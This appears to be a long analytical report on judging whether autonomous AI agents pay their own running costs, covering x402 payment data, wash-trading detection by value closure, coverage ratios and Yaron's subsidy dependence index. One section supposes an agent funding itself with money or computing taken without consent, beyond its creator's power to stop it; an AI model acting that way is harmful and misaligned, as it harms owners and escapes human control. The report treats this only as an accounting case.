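The agent paid its bill in full and had $90 left over. Assuming the customers are independent, their payments covered 25% of its costs. Adding only the trading profit raises that to 45%, adding only the token fees raises it to 55%, and adding both raises it to 75%. The total exceeds 100% only if it includes token sales, which are investor money. A creator could truthfully say that outsiders paid 110% of the agent's costs that month, excluding the trading profit, while a critic could point out that customers paid only 25%.

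The 25% figure is the best one to put first, since nobody disputes that payments for a service are earnings. The other figures should follow, each with the receipt that accounts for the difference. Token fees should not count as independent income, because they come from people trading the token. Trading profits can count if the other parties to the trades are independent, but the accounts should also show the coverage ratio without those profits and identify who supplied the capital.

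Separate lines also let a reader test what would happen if interest in the token faded. If the token's price fell 93% and the same number of tokens were sold and traded, the fees would come to $6.30 and the treasury sale to $8.40. Total receipts would be $194.70, about 65% of the cost, and the $90 surplus would become a shortfall of about $105.

### Grants and donations

A grant or donation from a stranger can keep an agent running just as well as a sale. Andreessen's $50,000 would pay the invented agent's bills for almost 14 years. A hundred regular donors are also a safer source of income than one large customer, in the sense that each is less able to stop the agent by withholding money. But donors haven't agreed to buy anything, so donations are weak evidence of whether the agent's work is worth what it costs. They belong on their own line, with one-off gifts listed separately from regular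 ones.

A payment called a "grant" can be earnings or a gift, depending on its terms. If a foundation pays an agent $5,000 only after it delivers specified reports, the foundation is a customer, and the payment can be independent income. If the agent may keep the money whatever it does, the payment is a gift. A prize for winning a coding contest is closer to a sale, because the agent had to work for it.

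Two fundraisers at AI Village, a project that lets AI agents pursue goals on their own computers while the public watches, suggest how much donations can depend on attention. In 2025 the agents raised $1,984 over 30 days, with $1,481 going to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium (Tekofsky, *Season 1 Recap*). The 2026 agents used more capable models and produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but they raised $510, about 74% less (Tekofsky, 2026, *More capable AI, less money raised*).

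Tekofsky attributes the fall mainly to a loss of human interest. In 2025, most of the money came from people following the project, who could also chat with the agents and help them. In 2026, only agents could use the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI was less of a novelty. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and the 2026 agents also addressed most of their promotion to other AIs, which probably reduced donations. Even so, the agents' better work in 2026 didn't bring in more donations.

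None of this money went to the agents, so the income from both fundraisers is zero in their own accounts. The 2025 donations went to the two charities through the fundraising site JustGiving. A 2026 post signed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models taking part, directed donors to a page for Doctors Without Borders on Every.org, a similar site.

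## Checking that paying customers are independent of the creator

Payments for a service count as independent income only if the customers are independent of the creator, and a creator can fake customers cheaply. Suppose the creator of the question-answering agent opens 100 wallets and puts $3 in each, and every wallet pays for 30 questions at ten cents each. The agent sends the $300 back to the creator, who refills the wallets the next month. The agent appears to have 100 customers whose payments cover its full running cost of $300, but the creator is still paying for the server and the model.

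Published counts of x402 activity have the same weakness. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on Base, and describes the field as rapidly maturing. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million settlements in 30 days between 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, and concluded that x402 had established an active payment market. They checked that each payment was a real transfer, but not who had funded the buyers.

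A single pair of addresses can account for much of such a total. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that had paid one address 13.2 million times in the 52 days to early September 2026. If the payments were evenly spaced, about 5 million of them fell within the 30 days that Jin and colleagues studied. If their list of facilitators included the service that submitted these payments, more than 40% of the apparent market came from one buyer paying one seller.

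### Value closure

Investigators of crypto exchanges have long looked for *wash trading*, in which someone trades with themselves to make a market look busy. Ling and colleagues reviewed the usual signs and concluded that the only reliable one for payments between programs is *value closure*, where money circulates inside a cluster of linked addresses and never reaches an outside party.

In x402, a facilitator passes the buyer's money to the seller and never sends any back, so an ordinary sale gives the seller no reason to pay whoever funded the buyer. One treasury may fund many buyers' wallets for legitimate reasons. But if the seller's address then sends its revenue back to that treasury, somebody has deliberately made a second transfer, separate from the sale.

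To find such loops, Ling and colleagues drew a graph in which each point is an address and each arrow is a transfer of USDC. The arrows have three types: *settlements* from buyers to sellers, *funding* that arrives in buyers' wallets, and *sweeps* that move a seller's receipts to another address. The method then works as follows:

1. Pick the addresses that receive the most settlements, called *hubs*.
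2. Find the funder of every wallet that pays a hub.
3. If a group of payers shares a funder that deals almost exclusively with them and the hub, put the funder, the payers and the hub in one cluster.
4. Also link addresses that share an improbable pattern, such as the same unusual ending, which suggests that somebody generated them as a batch.
5. Follow the hub's sweeps to see whether the money leaves the cluster.

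Exchanges, bridges and other services with many unrelated customers can't link wallets in step 3.

Clustering wallets by operator greatly reduces the apparent number of customers. The busiest 112 paying wallets made half of the settlements on Base, but after clustering, just three operators accounted for half.

### Three classes of payment

The study covers 136,708,672 settlements, worth $44.1 million in total, made on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. Ling and colleagues classified each settlement by the two addresses involved, so one buyer can have payments in more than one class.

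| Class | What the records show | Share of settlements | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | Payer and recipient are the same address, or the whole cluster is closed | 21.20% | $23.86 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in one cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.42 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any cluster that includes the payer | 15.02% | $12.84 million |

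Most of the fictitious settlements were wallets paying themselves. The rest came from four clusters whose hubs received $779,489 and sent nothing outside the cluster. If even a cent leaves a cluster, its settlements count as internal instead of fictitious.

In some internal clusters, almost all settlements stayed inside the cluster. Ling and colleagues measure this with an *inflation factor*, a cluster's total settlements divided by those that reach an outsider. The factor was about 108 for a cluster around an operator called t54 and about 7,800 for another, ainalyst.

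Ling and colleagues conclude that independent payments were worth between $187,861 and $20.26 million. The upper figure counts every payment except those classed as fictitious. It includes internal payments because a platform might have real customers who pay outside the blockchain, and might record their usage as transfers between its own wallets. Without internal payments, the upper figure falls to $12.84 million.

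The lower figure, $187,861, is the unattributed money that reached sellers in x402's main catalog. It could be too low, because some genuine sellers aren't in the catalog. It could also be too high, because it would include purchases by a creator who lists a service and buys from it with a wallet funded through an exchange. The method finds no link between the buyer's and seller's addresses in that case.

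Most advertised sellers earned almost nothing. The catalog's Base listings led to 811 recipient addresses, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had taken in $10 or more. The median lifetime income for the 624 was $3.96, enough to run the invented agent for about nine and a half hours. When Ling and colleagues sent a request to each of the 910 websites behind the listings, only 474 replied with a working demand for payment.

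Bitquery's figures for August 2026 are similar. The median address among the 54,383 that received a payment on Base that month took in $2.50. Fewer than 6% of the sellers paid in July received anything in August, but nearly 97% of those with at least 1,000 payments in July were still trading. High earnings are rare enough to deserve a closer look, especially since the catalog's largest earners were hubs of fictitious or internal clusters.

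### The lnpay cluster

The largest cluster by number of settlements belongs to lnpay, a payment gateway. A funder put in 10,000 USDC and started 337 wallets with $50 or $40 each. Those wallets made 31,551,433 payments to lnpay's hub, which is 23% of all the settlements in the study. The payments averaged 1.3 cents, and the wallets paid no outside seller.

The hub received $415,765 and sent $408,848 of it, or 98.34%, straight back to the funder. The original $10,000 would have had to go round about 42 times to produce those receipts. (Giving 337 wallets at least $40 each takes at least $13,480, so some of the starting money had probably been round the loop already or came from another source.)

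If the hub were an agent's wallet, its incoming payments would look like $415,765 of income from 337 customers. All but $6,917 of that went back to the funder. Even the remaining $6,917 isn't evidence of sales, because nearly all the customers' money came from inside the cluster. Ling and colleagues classed the payments as internal instead of fictitious because the $6,917 didn't return to the funder.

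The gateway's product page carries the name of AIsa, a San Francisco company that sells AI agents access to models and data. When it announced $6.5 million in funding, AIsa (2026) reported more than 50,000 registered agents and cited its rank as the top seller on x402's public leaderboard. ChainCatcher's *AIsa has accumulated over 10.5 million transactions on the x402 network* (2025) quoted unnamed insiders who considered the number of transactions a better sign of real activity than their value. The cluster is a good reason to reject that argument, because repeatedly sending a small sum in a circle can produce any number of transactions.

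However, the cluster doesn't prove that AIsa lacks customers. AIsa bills in ordinary money as well as stablecoins, and Ling and colleagues cite the gateway's own page to document how providers fund agents' wallets from one treasury. Customers might pay AIsa by card while the company uses the small blockchain payments to record what each agent consumes. The income would then be in AIsa's billing records, and the payments to the hub would be internal bookkeeping. Adding the hub payments to the card payments would count the same sales twice. Ling and colleagues make no claim about the operator's intentions or its business off the blockchain.

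### Why timing and amounts don't expose fake customers

On an exchange used by people, a trader who makes identical trades at exact intervals all night looks suspicious. Many x402 customers are programs that pay fixed prices on a schedule, so the same behavior is normal for them. A creator can write a script that imitates these customers or adds random delays.

A long payment history doesn't show that a customer is independent either, since an agent's longest-standing customer may be a script that its creator left running. Ling and colleagues found that fake customers usually reuse their wallets. Only about 2% of payers in the fictitious class were active on just one day, compared with 73% of all payers. The typical fictitious payer stayed active for 220 days, while the typical customer of an advertised service with no known operator stayed for 16.

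The time of day was more informative. Ling and colleagues scored how strongly each payer's activity rose and fell over 24 hours, with 0 meaning a constant rate. The median was 0.79 for customers of advertised services, 0.12 for payers in internal clusters and 0.08 for fictitious payers. A randomly chosen customer of an advertised service scores higher than a randomly chosen fictitious payer about 85% of the time. But the difference probably reflects people using software while they are awake. A real customer's agent that monitors prices around the clock would score near zero, and a creator can program a script to pause at night.

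Events that several wallets share are better evidence than one wallet's regularity. In the t54 cluster, 70% of the payers made their first payment on the same day. In the ainalyst cluster, the hub sent a payer money and got it back 16 seconds later. Unrelated customers have little reason to behave this way, though publicity can bring many strangers at once. The jump in x402 payments in October 2025 coincided with the launch of PING, a token that people bought through x402. (Those buyers may have been independent, but they were buying a token, so their money was investor money.)

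Ling and colleagues also tried to judge the unattributed payers by behavior alone. Seven people labeled 500 sampled payers, and models trained on the 438 clear cases classed 88% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. Ling and colleagues left this result out of their main figures because the labelers could have mistaken ordinary software for fake customers, and the models would have learned the same mistake. For the same reason, an investigator should not reject a customer just because it acts like a machine.

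### TRM's estimate of agent commerce

A separate estimate from TRM Labs looks similar to the one by Ling and colleagues, but it addresses the different question of how much x402 commerce comes from AI agents. Hodge started with $52.7 million in settlements on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This left $25.62 million, about half the original amount.

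Hodge then applied two tests to identify which payers were agents. The permissive test accepted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also required that this pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in the ERC-8004 registry or have paid more than one seller. Agents accounted for 0.6% of the remaining commerce (about $154,000) under the strict test and 7.5% (about $1.92 million) under the permissive one. Hodge estimates agents' spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the strict figure much better.

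These tests assume that an agent shops around, so an agent that buys one service at a fixed price counts as a script. Hodge acknowledges that this may understate the total. The tests would exclude every customer who uses x402 only to buy ten-cent questions from the invented agent, even if all of them were AI agents. An agent that makes large purchases also fails. The screens can also remove genuine sellers. If the invented agent had nine corporate clients, the ten-buyer rule would discard its whole income.

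None of the three screens checks who funded the buyers. A hub like lnpay's, with 337 wallets paying it, would satisfy the ten-buyer rule, and a creator's own agent could pass even the strict test by buying from several services at varying prices. But a person or a simple script can be an independent customer. Whether an agent supports itself depends on where its customers' money comes from, not on whether the customers are AI, so it would be a mistake to apply the 0.6% or the 7.5% to an agent's income.

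Other filters come closer to testing independence but are hard to apply to a single agent. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares a reported $24 million in agent payments over 30 days with about $3 million found on the blockchain. The analytics firm Artemis reduced that to $1.6 million by removing wallets that paid themselves or cycled money. According to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*, the Artemis filter classed an average of 64% of x402 transactions as gamed between November 2025 and February 2026. Because Artemis keeps its detailed rules secret to stop projects from evading them, nobody else can check how it classifies a particular customer.

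### Checking one agent's customers

The value-closure test can be adapted to a single agent's receipts. It requires the ledger, the list of the creator's addresses and a search depth chosen in advance.

1. Identify the true payer of each receipt, which is the signer of an x402 payment or the client named in an escrow record.
2. Trace the money behind each payment upstream, and record the payer's first funder separately.
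3. Group payers that share a funder, and check who else that funder pays.
4. Trace the agent's own payments downstream, including any surplus it sends to its creator.
5. Look for a return path from the agent to its customers or their funders, and compare the amounts and dates.
6. Ask for evidence that the agent delivered something, such as server logs that match the payments.
7. Report how much income has positive evidence of independence and how much the search could not rule out.

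Step 4 matters because a payment that looks genuine may be half of a loop. A payment from the agent to its creator is part of a loop only if the creator uses the money to fund customers, since the creator may otherwise just be taking a profit. It also isn't a loop if the agent pays a large cloud company that happens to employ one of the agent's customers. As with any trace, the path should carry enough money to explain the sale and stop at services with many unrelated users.

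Step 3 should include payments among the customers themselves, because money can also pass along a chain without coming back. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, found such a chain in one x402 contract's records on Base. On 4 December 2025, somebody sent $9,997 through a series of addresses, halving the payment at each step. At least 42% of that day's $103,687 in settlements was the same money counted again. Shen and colleagues regard the number of distinct economic counterparties as harder to inflate than the number or value of payments. That is true only after somebody has worked out which addresses have the same owner, since 1,473 addresses were active that day.

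Suppose the invented agent receives $240 in a month from 60 wallets. Tracing their money gives four groups.

| Payers | Paid | What the search found | Evidence of independence | Not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 wallets | $90 | One address funds only these wallets, and the agent sent it $90 | $0 | $0 |
| 20 wallets | $60 | The money came from an exchange | $0 | $60 |
| 10 wallets | $50 | A platform's treasury funds these wallets and many others that buy elsewhere | $0 | $50 |
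| 5 wallets | $40 | Known businesses confirmed their orders, and no trail leads to the creator | $40 | $40 |
| **Total** | **$240** | | **$40** | **$150** |

The agent costs $300 to run. The search supports only 13% of that cost being covered by independent customers, though they could cover up to 50%. Total receipts would put the share at 80%. The creator could narrow the 13–50% range by helping the exchange's customers come forward or by obtaining the platform's records.

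None of the first group's payments count as independent income, even if the investigator never learns who owns the funding address. Income isn't independent if it comes from a party that the agent funds, and the agent sent that address as much as the 25 wallets paid. If it had sent only $30, up to $60 of the group's payments could still be independent, and the last column should include that amount.

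When a creator gives customers free credits, the investigator should also subtract the spent credits from the agent's income. If each new customer receives $5 to try the service, the first $5 they spend is the creator's money. A customer who spends $45, including the credit, has still supplied $40, so excluding that customer altogether would understate the agent's income.

### Links that mislead and links that nobody finds

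Customers may share a funder only because they use the same wallet service. The rule Ling and colleagues apply to shared funders normally excludes large platforms. It works less well when one company provides both the wallets and the service, as lnpay may do, because all its customers pay the same hub.

Direct transfers between customers' wallets can mislead in the same way. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (2026), a study of the Ethereum privacy system Railgun, assumes that an address that deposits into the system and one that withdraws from it belong to the same user if either has sent money to the other. People often move money between their own accounts, but they also pay friends and suppliers, and the study acknowledges that the rule may produce false links.

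Ling and colleagues tested how much their results depend on shared funders. The three largest internal clusters, which made 51% of all settlements, each had evidence beyond a shared funder, such as money returning to the funder or wallets starting on the same day. Treating every cluster without such evidence as possibly independent reduced the fictitious and internal share from 85% to 72%. For a single agent, one large customer can determine whether it counts as self-funding or subsidized, so it is worth requiring more than a shared funder before rejecting a group of payers.

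Nobody knows how often the clustering is wrong, because there is no list of x402 customers known to be genuine or fake. Researchers have had comparable data in criminal cases, where *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) checked Chainalysis's address labels against data from three illicit services that the authorities had seized. An agent's creator could make a small version of this test possible by sharing the sales records for a sample of customers.

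Failing to find a link is even weaker evidence. A creator can send the agent's receipts to an exchange and withdraw the same amount to new wallets, which breaks the loop on the blockchain. The customers' payments then count as unattributed, although the creator still funds them. A creator with enough money doesn't need to recover the payments at all.

In the pair of addresses that Bitquery found, the buyer paid 183,820 different prices, averaging about seven tenths of a cent, which might suggest a customer paying for exactly what it used. The seller's address collected roughly $90,000 and made only six payments out, so there was no loop of payments to find. But the records would look the same if one person owned both addresses and left the money in the seller's. Timing, amounts and value closure can't show whether the two are independent, but evidence about the buyer's funder or the seller's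 records of what it delivered might.

Auditors should also repeat the search after a few months, because money that is still in the agent's wallet in June may return to the customers' funder in September. They would then have to remove income that had seemed independent from the June accounts.

### Customers that are themselves subsidized agents

An agent's customer may be another AI agent that earns nothing and depends on top-ups from its own creator. Grigera Naón's article cites repeat funding as a sign that developers are making automated commerce part of everyday work. Repeat funding also suggests that many agents buying services may depend on their developers' money.

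A customer that spends someone else's money can still be independent. If a stranger gives an agent $200 a month and it spends the money on the seller's answers, the stranger is in effect the customer, just as a company is when its employee buys something with company money. The investigator should therefore trace each customer's money back to whoever supplies it, which is called *look-through*. The customer is not independent if that money comes from the seller or the seller's creator.

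The income is independent of the creator but may not last. If the stranger loses interest, the invented agent loses $200 a month. The accounts should therefore note which large customers depend on a sponsor and whether several depend on the same one, because ten customer agents funded by one company are a single source of money.

Tracing a customer's money to its source is harder when agents buy from each other. Suppose two creators agree that their agents will each buy $100 of services from the other every month. Neither creator directly funds the other's agent, and each agent has $100 in monthly sales to an outside customer. But the agents receive no money from anyone else, and their creators still have to pay the server bills. Subtracting each agent's purchases from the other agent from its sales to that agent gives zero, which in this case is the correct figure for its independent income.

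That subtraction would be unfair to two agents that need each other's work. A translation agent and a research agent, for example, might each save money by buying from the other instead of from a more expensive supplier. Their purchases are then ordinary costs, and their sales are ordinary income. To identify such cases, an investigator can ask whether each agent used what it bought and would have paid another supplier for it. If that is unclear, the investigator can draw up a joint account for the two agents that counts only money from outside the pair.

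Platforms can also subsidize customers. A marketplace that refunds agents' spending, or rewards them with tokens for transacting, may be the real payer. Ling and colleagues point out that public rankings count completed transactions and that some tokens' promoters cite the same numbers, which gives sellers and buyers a reason to trade just to raise the counts. If the marketplace has no connection to the agent's creator, refunded purchases can count as independent income, but they belong on a separate line because they may stop when the promotion ends.

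### Money and computing taken without consent

An agent could also cover its costs with money or computing taken without the owner's consent. The 2023 METR study named cybercrime as one way an agent might raise money. This income meets the definition of independent income because it comes from a party that neither the creator nor the agent controls or funds, and it is neither an investment nor a gift. An agent that relies on it can therefore be self-supporting without selling anything.

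Leaving such income out would give a less accurate picture of who can stop the agent. Suppose an agent costs $300 a month to run. It uses $220 worth of computing without permission and pays the remaining $80 with money it has taken. Its creator contributes nothing, so the creator can't stop it by withdrawing funding, and it has no customers who could stop it by leaving. It would lose its support only if the computers' owners cut off its access or somebody froze the money.

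The accounts should record the money and the computing on a separate line from sales. They should enter unauthorized computing there at its normal price, as both a receipt and a cost, like a server bill that the creator pays. Otherwise the agent in the example would appear to cost only $80 a month to run. The full accounts show a coverage ratio of 100%, none of it from sales.

Blockchain records don't show whether the owner of the money consented to a transfer, because a transfer needs only a valid signature from the wallet's key. A payment made without a sale may have been a donation, so an investigator would need other evidence of a lack of consent, such as a complaint from the owner or an order to freeze the funds. Unauthorized computing may leave no trace in the wallet. An agent that does much more work than its known spending could pay for may be using computing without permission, but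 it may instead have free credits or a creator who makes unrecorded payments.

How to record the money also depends on who took it. If the creator took it and then sent it to the agent, it is a creator top-up. If the agent received it directly but the creator chose the target and did most of the work, the agent still depends on the creator's labor, which belongs on the line for unpaid help. In either case, the owner may be entitled to get the money back, so the accounts should also list it as a possible debt.

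## Measuring self-support and dating the change

After sorting an agent's receipts and listing its bills, an investigator can easily calculate what share of its costs the agent pays. Choosing the period to measure is harder because small agents often earn their money in a few large payments, so one month's figures can lead to the opposite conclusion from the quarter's.

### Four measures

The *coverage ratio* is the agent's independent income divided by its full running cost. A ratio of 1 means that independent customers paid exactly that cost.

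*Net independent inflow* expresses the same comparison in dollars, as independent income minus full running cost. An agent that earns $150 and costs $300 has the same ratio as one that earns $15,000 and costs $30,000. A hobbyist could cover the first agent's $150 shortfall for years, but few could cover the second's $15,000.

*Time to exhaustion without sponsors* is how long the agent could run if its creator and investors stopped paying today. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a currency anchored to the cost of computing, models an agent's treasury as last period's balance plus revenue minus operating cost. Revenue in that equation can come from anybody. Counting only independent income gives:

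months left = balance / (monthly cost − monthly independent income)

If income is at least as large as cost, the money never runs out and the formula doesn't apply. The balance should include everything the agent can still turn into running time. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a network of file servers that rent their own hardware with Bitcoin. Each server adds up its prepaid days, its credit with the hosting marketplace and the Bitcoin it could convert into more days. The result still depends on the price of computing, which, as *ClawCoin* points out, changes how much work the same balance buys.

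*Customer concentration* is the sum of the squared shares of independent income that come from each customer. Ten equal customers give 10 × 0.1², or 0.10, and a single customer gives 1. Dividing 1 by the concentration gives the equivalent number of equal customers. Customers that depend on the same sponsor count as one.

### A twelve-month example

The question-answering agent starts the year with an empty wallet and costs $300 a month to run. The last two columns show the coverage ratio for each month alone and for the three months ending with it.

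| Month | Independent income | Creator top-up | Closing balance | One-month ratio | Three-month ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $300 | $0 | 0.00 | |
| 2 | $0 | $300 | $0 | 0.00 | |
| 3 | $30 | $300 | $30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 4 | $20 | $300 | $50 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 5 | $400 | $0 | $150 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| 6 | $60 | $200 | $110 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 7 | $150 | $150 | $110 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 8 | $220 | $80 | $110 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
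| 9 | $310 | $0 | $120 | 1.03 | 0.76 |
| 10 | $330 | $0 | $150 | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| 11 | $350 | $0 | $200 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| 12 | $360 | $0 | $260 | 1.20 | 1.16 |

In month 5 the agent won a $370 bounty for finding an error in a company's accounts. Judged on that month alone, it had become self-funding, but in month 6 it covered a fifth of its costs and the creator had to step in again. The three-month ratio never came near 1 until regular sales had grown. It first passed 1 in month 11. (The dip in month 8 is also the bounty's doing, since that was the first three-month period without it.)

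Suppose the investigator learns that one customer, who has paid $200 a month since month 9, is the creator using a new wallet. Independent income for the last three months drops from $1,040 to $440, and the final ratio falls from 1.16 to 0.49. The agent previously had no exhaustion date, but with independent income averaging $147 a month, the $260 in its wallet would last about seven weeks. The creator had also seemed to taper the top-ups to $80 and then stop, but the subsidy actually rose to $200 a month.

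Measuring customer concentration could have flagged this. If the other customers paid $10 a month each, concentration over the last three months is 0.34, the same as with about three equal customers. But a creator who split the $200 evenly among 20 wallets would reduce it to 0.03, the same as with 35 equal customers. The measure is therefore useful only after someone has grouped the wallets by funder.

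### Yaron's subsidy dependence index

Lenders in poor countries raised the same measurement problem decades ago. Governments and donors support development finance institutions so that they can lend to people whom ordinary banks tend to turn away. Jacob Yaron proposed the *subsidy dependence index* in *Assessing Development Finance Institutions* (1992) because standard measures of profit gave a poor picture of what these lenders cost their backers. Schreiner and Yaron (1999), in *The Subsidy Dependence Index and Recent Attempts to Adjust It*, set out the formula:

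index = S / (LP × i)

S = m × E + A × (m − c) + K − P

The denominator is what borrowers pay, the average loan portfolio LP times the interest rate i. The numerator S, the subsidy, starts with the lender's average equity E times m, the return that society could have earned on the money elsewhere. To this it adds the discount on public loans, which is the average debt A times the gap between m and the rate c that the lender pays. It also adds K, which covers cash grants booked as revenue and bills that somebody else paid. Subtracting the reported profit P leaves the part of the cost that the lender couldn't have paid back.

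In their worked example, a lender has equity of 1,100 and public debt of 200. Society's return is 10%, and the lender pays 5% on the debt. Grants and bills paid by others come to 500, reported profit is 200, and borrowers pay 420 in interest.

S = 110 + 10 + 500 − 200 = 420

The index is 420/420, or 1.00. This means that, all else equal, the lender would have to double its interest rate from 40% to 80% to do without subsidy, even though it reports a profit.

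For an AI agent, the subsidy can be simplified to the part of the running cost that independent income doesn't cover:

index = (full running cost − independent income) / independent income

This equals 1 divided by the coverage ratio, minus 1. Over the whole year, the example agent earned $2,230 and cost $3,600, so its coverage ratio was 0.62 and its index was 0.61, meaning income would have had to be 61% higher to cover the year's costs. (The two figures are similar only by coincidence.) At that index, an agent charging ten cents a question would need to charge about 16 cents to break even, assuming the higher price drove nobody away. The main reason to report the index is that a required increase is easier to picture than a coverage ratio. The index is awkward for young agents because it is undefined when income is zero, and the example agent's index jumps to 14 in month 4.

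The simplification leaves out the charge for capital. That charge is tiny for an agent with $260 in its wallet, but it matters for an agent that lives on an endowment. For example, 4% interest on $90,000 would pay the invented agent's monthly bill. Charging the agent 4% for the use of that money would add $300 a month to its costs and cancel the interest. In *How To Measure The Subsidy Received By A Development Finance Institution*, Schreiner argues that even Yaron's version understates subsidy, because past subsidies act like equity and their continued use has a cost.

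The economist Shahidur Khandker and colleagues disputed the denominator, wanting to divide the subsidy by income from loans and investments together instead of loan income alone. Schreiner and Yaron replied by giving the same imaginary lender an extra grant of 1,000, which it invested at 6% instead of lending. The subsidy rose from 420 to 463 with no increase in lending. Yaron's index rose from 1.00 to 1.10, as it should, but Khandker's ratio fell from 0.988 to 0.953. An agent's accounts can be distorted in the same way if interest on the creator's money is counted alongside sales.

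Averaging monthly indexes can also mislead. In months 6 to 8, the example agent's index was 4.00, 1.00 and 0.36, for an average of 1.79. Dividing the total uncovered cost for the three months, $470, by the total income, $430, gives 1.09, the correct measure of how much more the agent needed to earn. Schreiner and Yaron criticized a study of ten lenders for averaging yearly indexes. The coverage ratio should also be calculated from totals whenever costs vary from month to month.

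### How long a window, and how sure

Qu and colleagues don't specify the period over which an agent must break even, but in the example, whether the agent breaks even depends on the length of that period.

| Length of window | First month with a ratio above 1 | Ratio at the end of month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 5, because of the bounty | 1.20 |
| Two months | 10 | 1.18 |
| Three months | 11 | 1.16 |
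| Six months | Not yet | 0.96 |
| Twelve months | Not yet | 0.62 |

Over a short window the ratio depends too much on luck, while a long window includes months that no longer describe the agent. A workable minimum is the longest ordinary gap between large bills or large payments. An agent that pays for its server once a year needs either a yearly window or a ledger that spreads the bill over twelve months. An agent that relies on a bounty every four months needs a window that includes several bounties. The investigator should also recalculate the ratio without the largest payment. For months 3 to 5, this lowers the ratio from 0.50 to 0.09. The window should be chosen before the ratio is calculated, since a creator who picks it afterward can usually find one that makes the agent look more self-supporting.

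An agent can become self-funding solely because its costs fall. Qu and colleagues observe that some agent frameworks use a great deal of model time while prices are falling fast, and they mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour in certain configurations. Running at that rate all month would cost roughly $720. If a price cut halved that, an agent earning $400 a month would go from a revenue-to-cost ratio of 0.56 to 1.11 without any new customers. Qu and colleagues also note a lack of benchmarks that measure revenue and cost together, so there is little outside evidence of what ratio is normal.

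Because income is irregular, the ratio needs an interval as well as a single figure. If customers arrive and leave independently, the standard error of income, as a fraction of income, is roughly the square root of customer concentration. For the small customers who seemed to be paying in the last three months, concentration is 0.028 and its square root is 0.17. The 95% interval is the ratio plus or minus about twice that fraction of itself, so a ratio of 1.16 has an interval of 0.77 to 1.54. With one customer paying $200 a month, the square root is 0.59 and the interval runs from zero to about 2.5. If all customers paid the same amount, an agent would need more than 200 of them before a ratio of 1.16 was clearly above 1.

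When the agent has many customers, the investigator can get an interval with fewer assumptions by *bootstrapping*. The investigator draws customers at random from the real list, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as long as the list, then recalculates the ratio, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Each draw should include all of a customer's payments, because when a customer leaves, the agent loses all of their future payments together. Neither method covers the risk that a customer is secretly the creator, so the accounts still need the separate range for unconfirmed customers.

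### Dating the change

A moving ratio dates a change late because its window still includes months from before the change. In the example, income has exceeded cost every month since month 9, but the three-month ratio did not pass 1 until month 11. Change-point methods estimate the date when a series began to behave differently. One of the simplest is *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, which factories use to detect when a machine has drifted out of adjustment.

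For an agent, the running sum can be:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + independent income − full running cost)

The investigator sets a threshold in advance and reports a change when the sum reaches it. The estimated start is the first month after the sum was last at zero. With a threshold of $150, half a month's cost, the example goes like this:

| Month | Income minus cost | Running sum |
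|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Negative | $0 |
| 5 | +$100 | $100 |
| 6 | −$240 | $0 |
| 7 and 8 | Negative | $0 |
| 9 | +$10 | $10 |
| 10 | +$30 | $40 |
| 11 | +$50 | $90 |
| 12 | +$60 | $150 |

The sum reaches the threshold in month 12, when there is enough evidence to say that the agent has begun to cover its costs. The estimated date of that change is month 9. A threshold of $100 would have caused a false alarm because of the bounty, and the sum would not yet have reached a threshold of $300.

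Comparing income with a reference level below cost detects growth in sales sooner but doesn't show whether the agent supports itself. With a reference level of $150, the bounty lifts the sum to $250 and later sales keep it above zero, so the method dates the growth to month 5. Limiting how much one payment can add to the sum avoids this error.

Dating the end of the top-ups separately is a useful check. In the example, the last top-up came in month 8, so the two dates are consistent. If income had risen in month 9 while top-ups continued to month 12, the creator might have been paying for growth, or the ledger might be missing a cost. Once the investigator reclassifies the $200 customer, income is below cost in every month after the fifth and the sum stays at zero from month 6 onward, so there is no change to assign a date to.

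### Lapses in support and promises of rescue

Surviving a real lapse in the creator's support is stronger evidence that an agent funds itself than a high coverage ratio is. If the investigator has missed a server that the creator pays for, the ratio is too high, and nothing reveals the mistake while the creator keeps paying. If the creator stops paying for everything, that server shuts down. A lapse therefore tests whether the agent can cover all its costs, including any the investigator missed.

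A lapse in top-ups is evidence of self-support only if it lasts longer than the agent's savings could. The example agent entered month 9 with $110, enough for 11 days at $300 a month, so four months without a top-up would be strong evidence if the lapse was genuine. An agent with $10,000 in its wallet could cover those four months from savings alone. Dogariu and Pouwelse simulated an extreme case in which the first server had €10,000 and no income. It copied itself, and its copies did the same, until there were 33 servers on day 25. The first server death came on day 49, and all the servers were dead by day 153. An observer in the second month would have found a thriving population that nobody was topping up, even though its coverage ratio was zero.

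The reason for the lapse also matters. In months 7 and 8, the creator's payments matched the shortfall to the dollar, and they stopped when the shortfall did. Even if all the customers had been independent, the lapse would show only that the agent needed no help in four good months. A lapse that begins because the creator's card expired or the creator lost interest is more informative, especially if it includes a month of poor sales.

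A creator may also have promised to rescue the agent if it runs short of money. The promise doesn't appear in the ledger unless the creator has to pay. But an agent that expects a rescue can hold a smaller reserve or accept riskier work, and its suppliers may extend credit they would otherwise refuse. Government promises have the same effect on banks, some of which keep operating with debts larger than their assets because depositors expect the state to pay.

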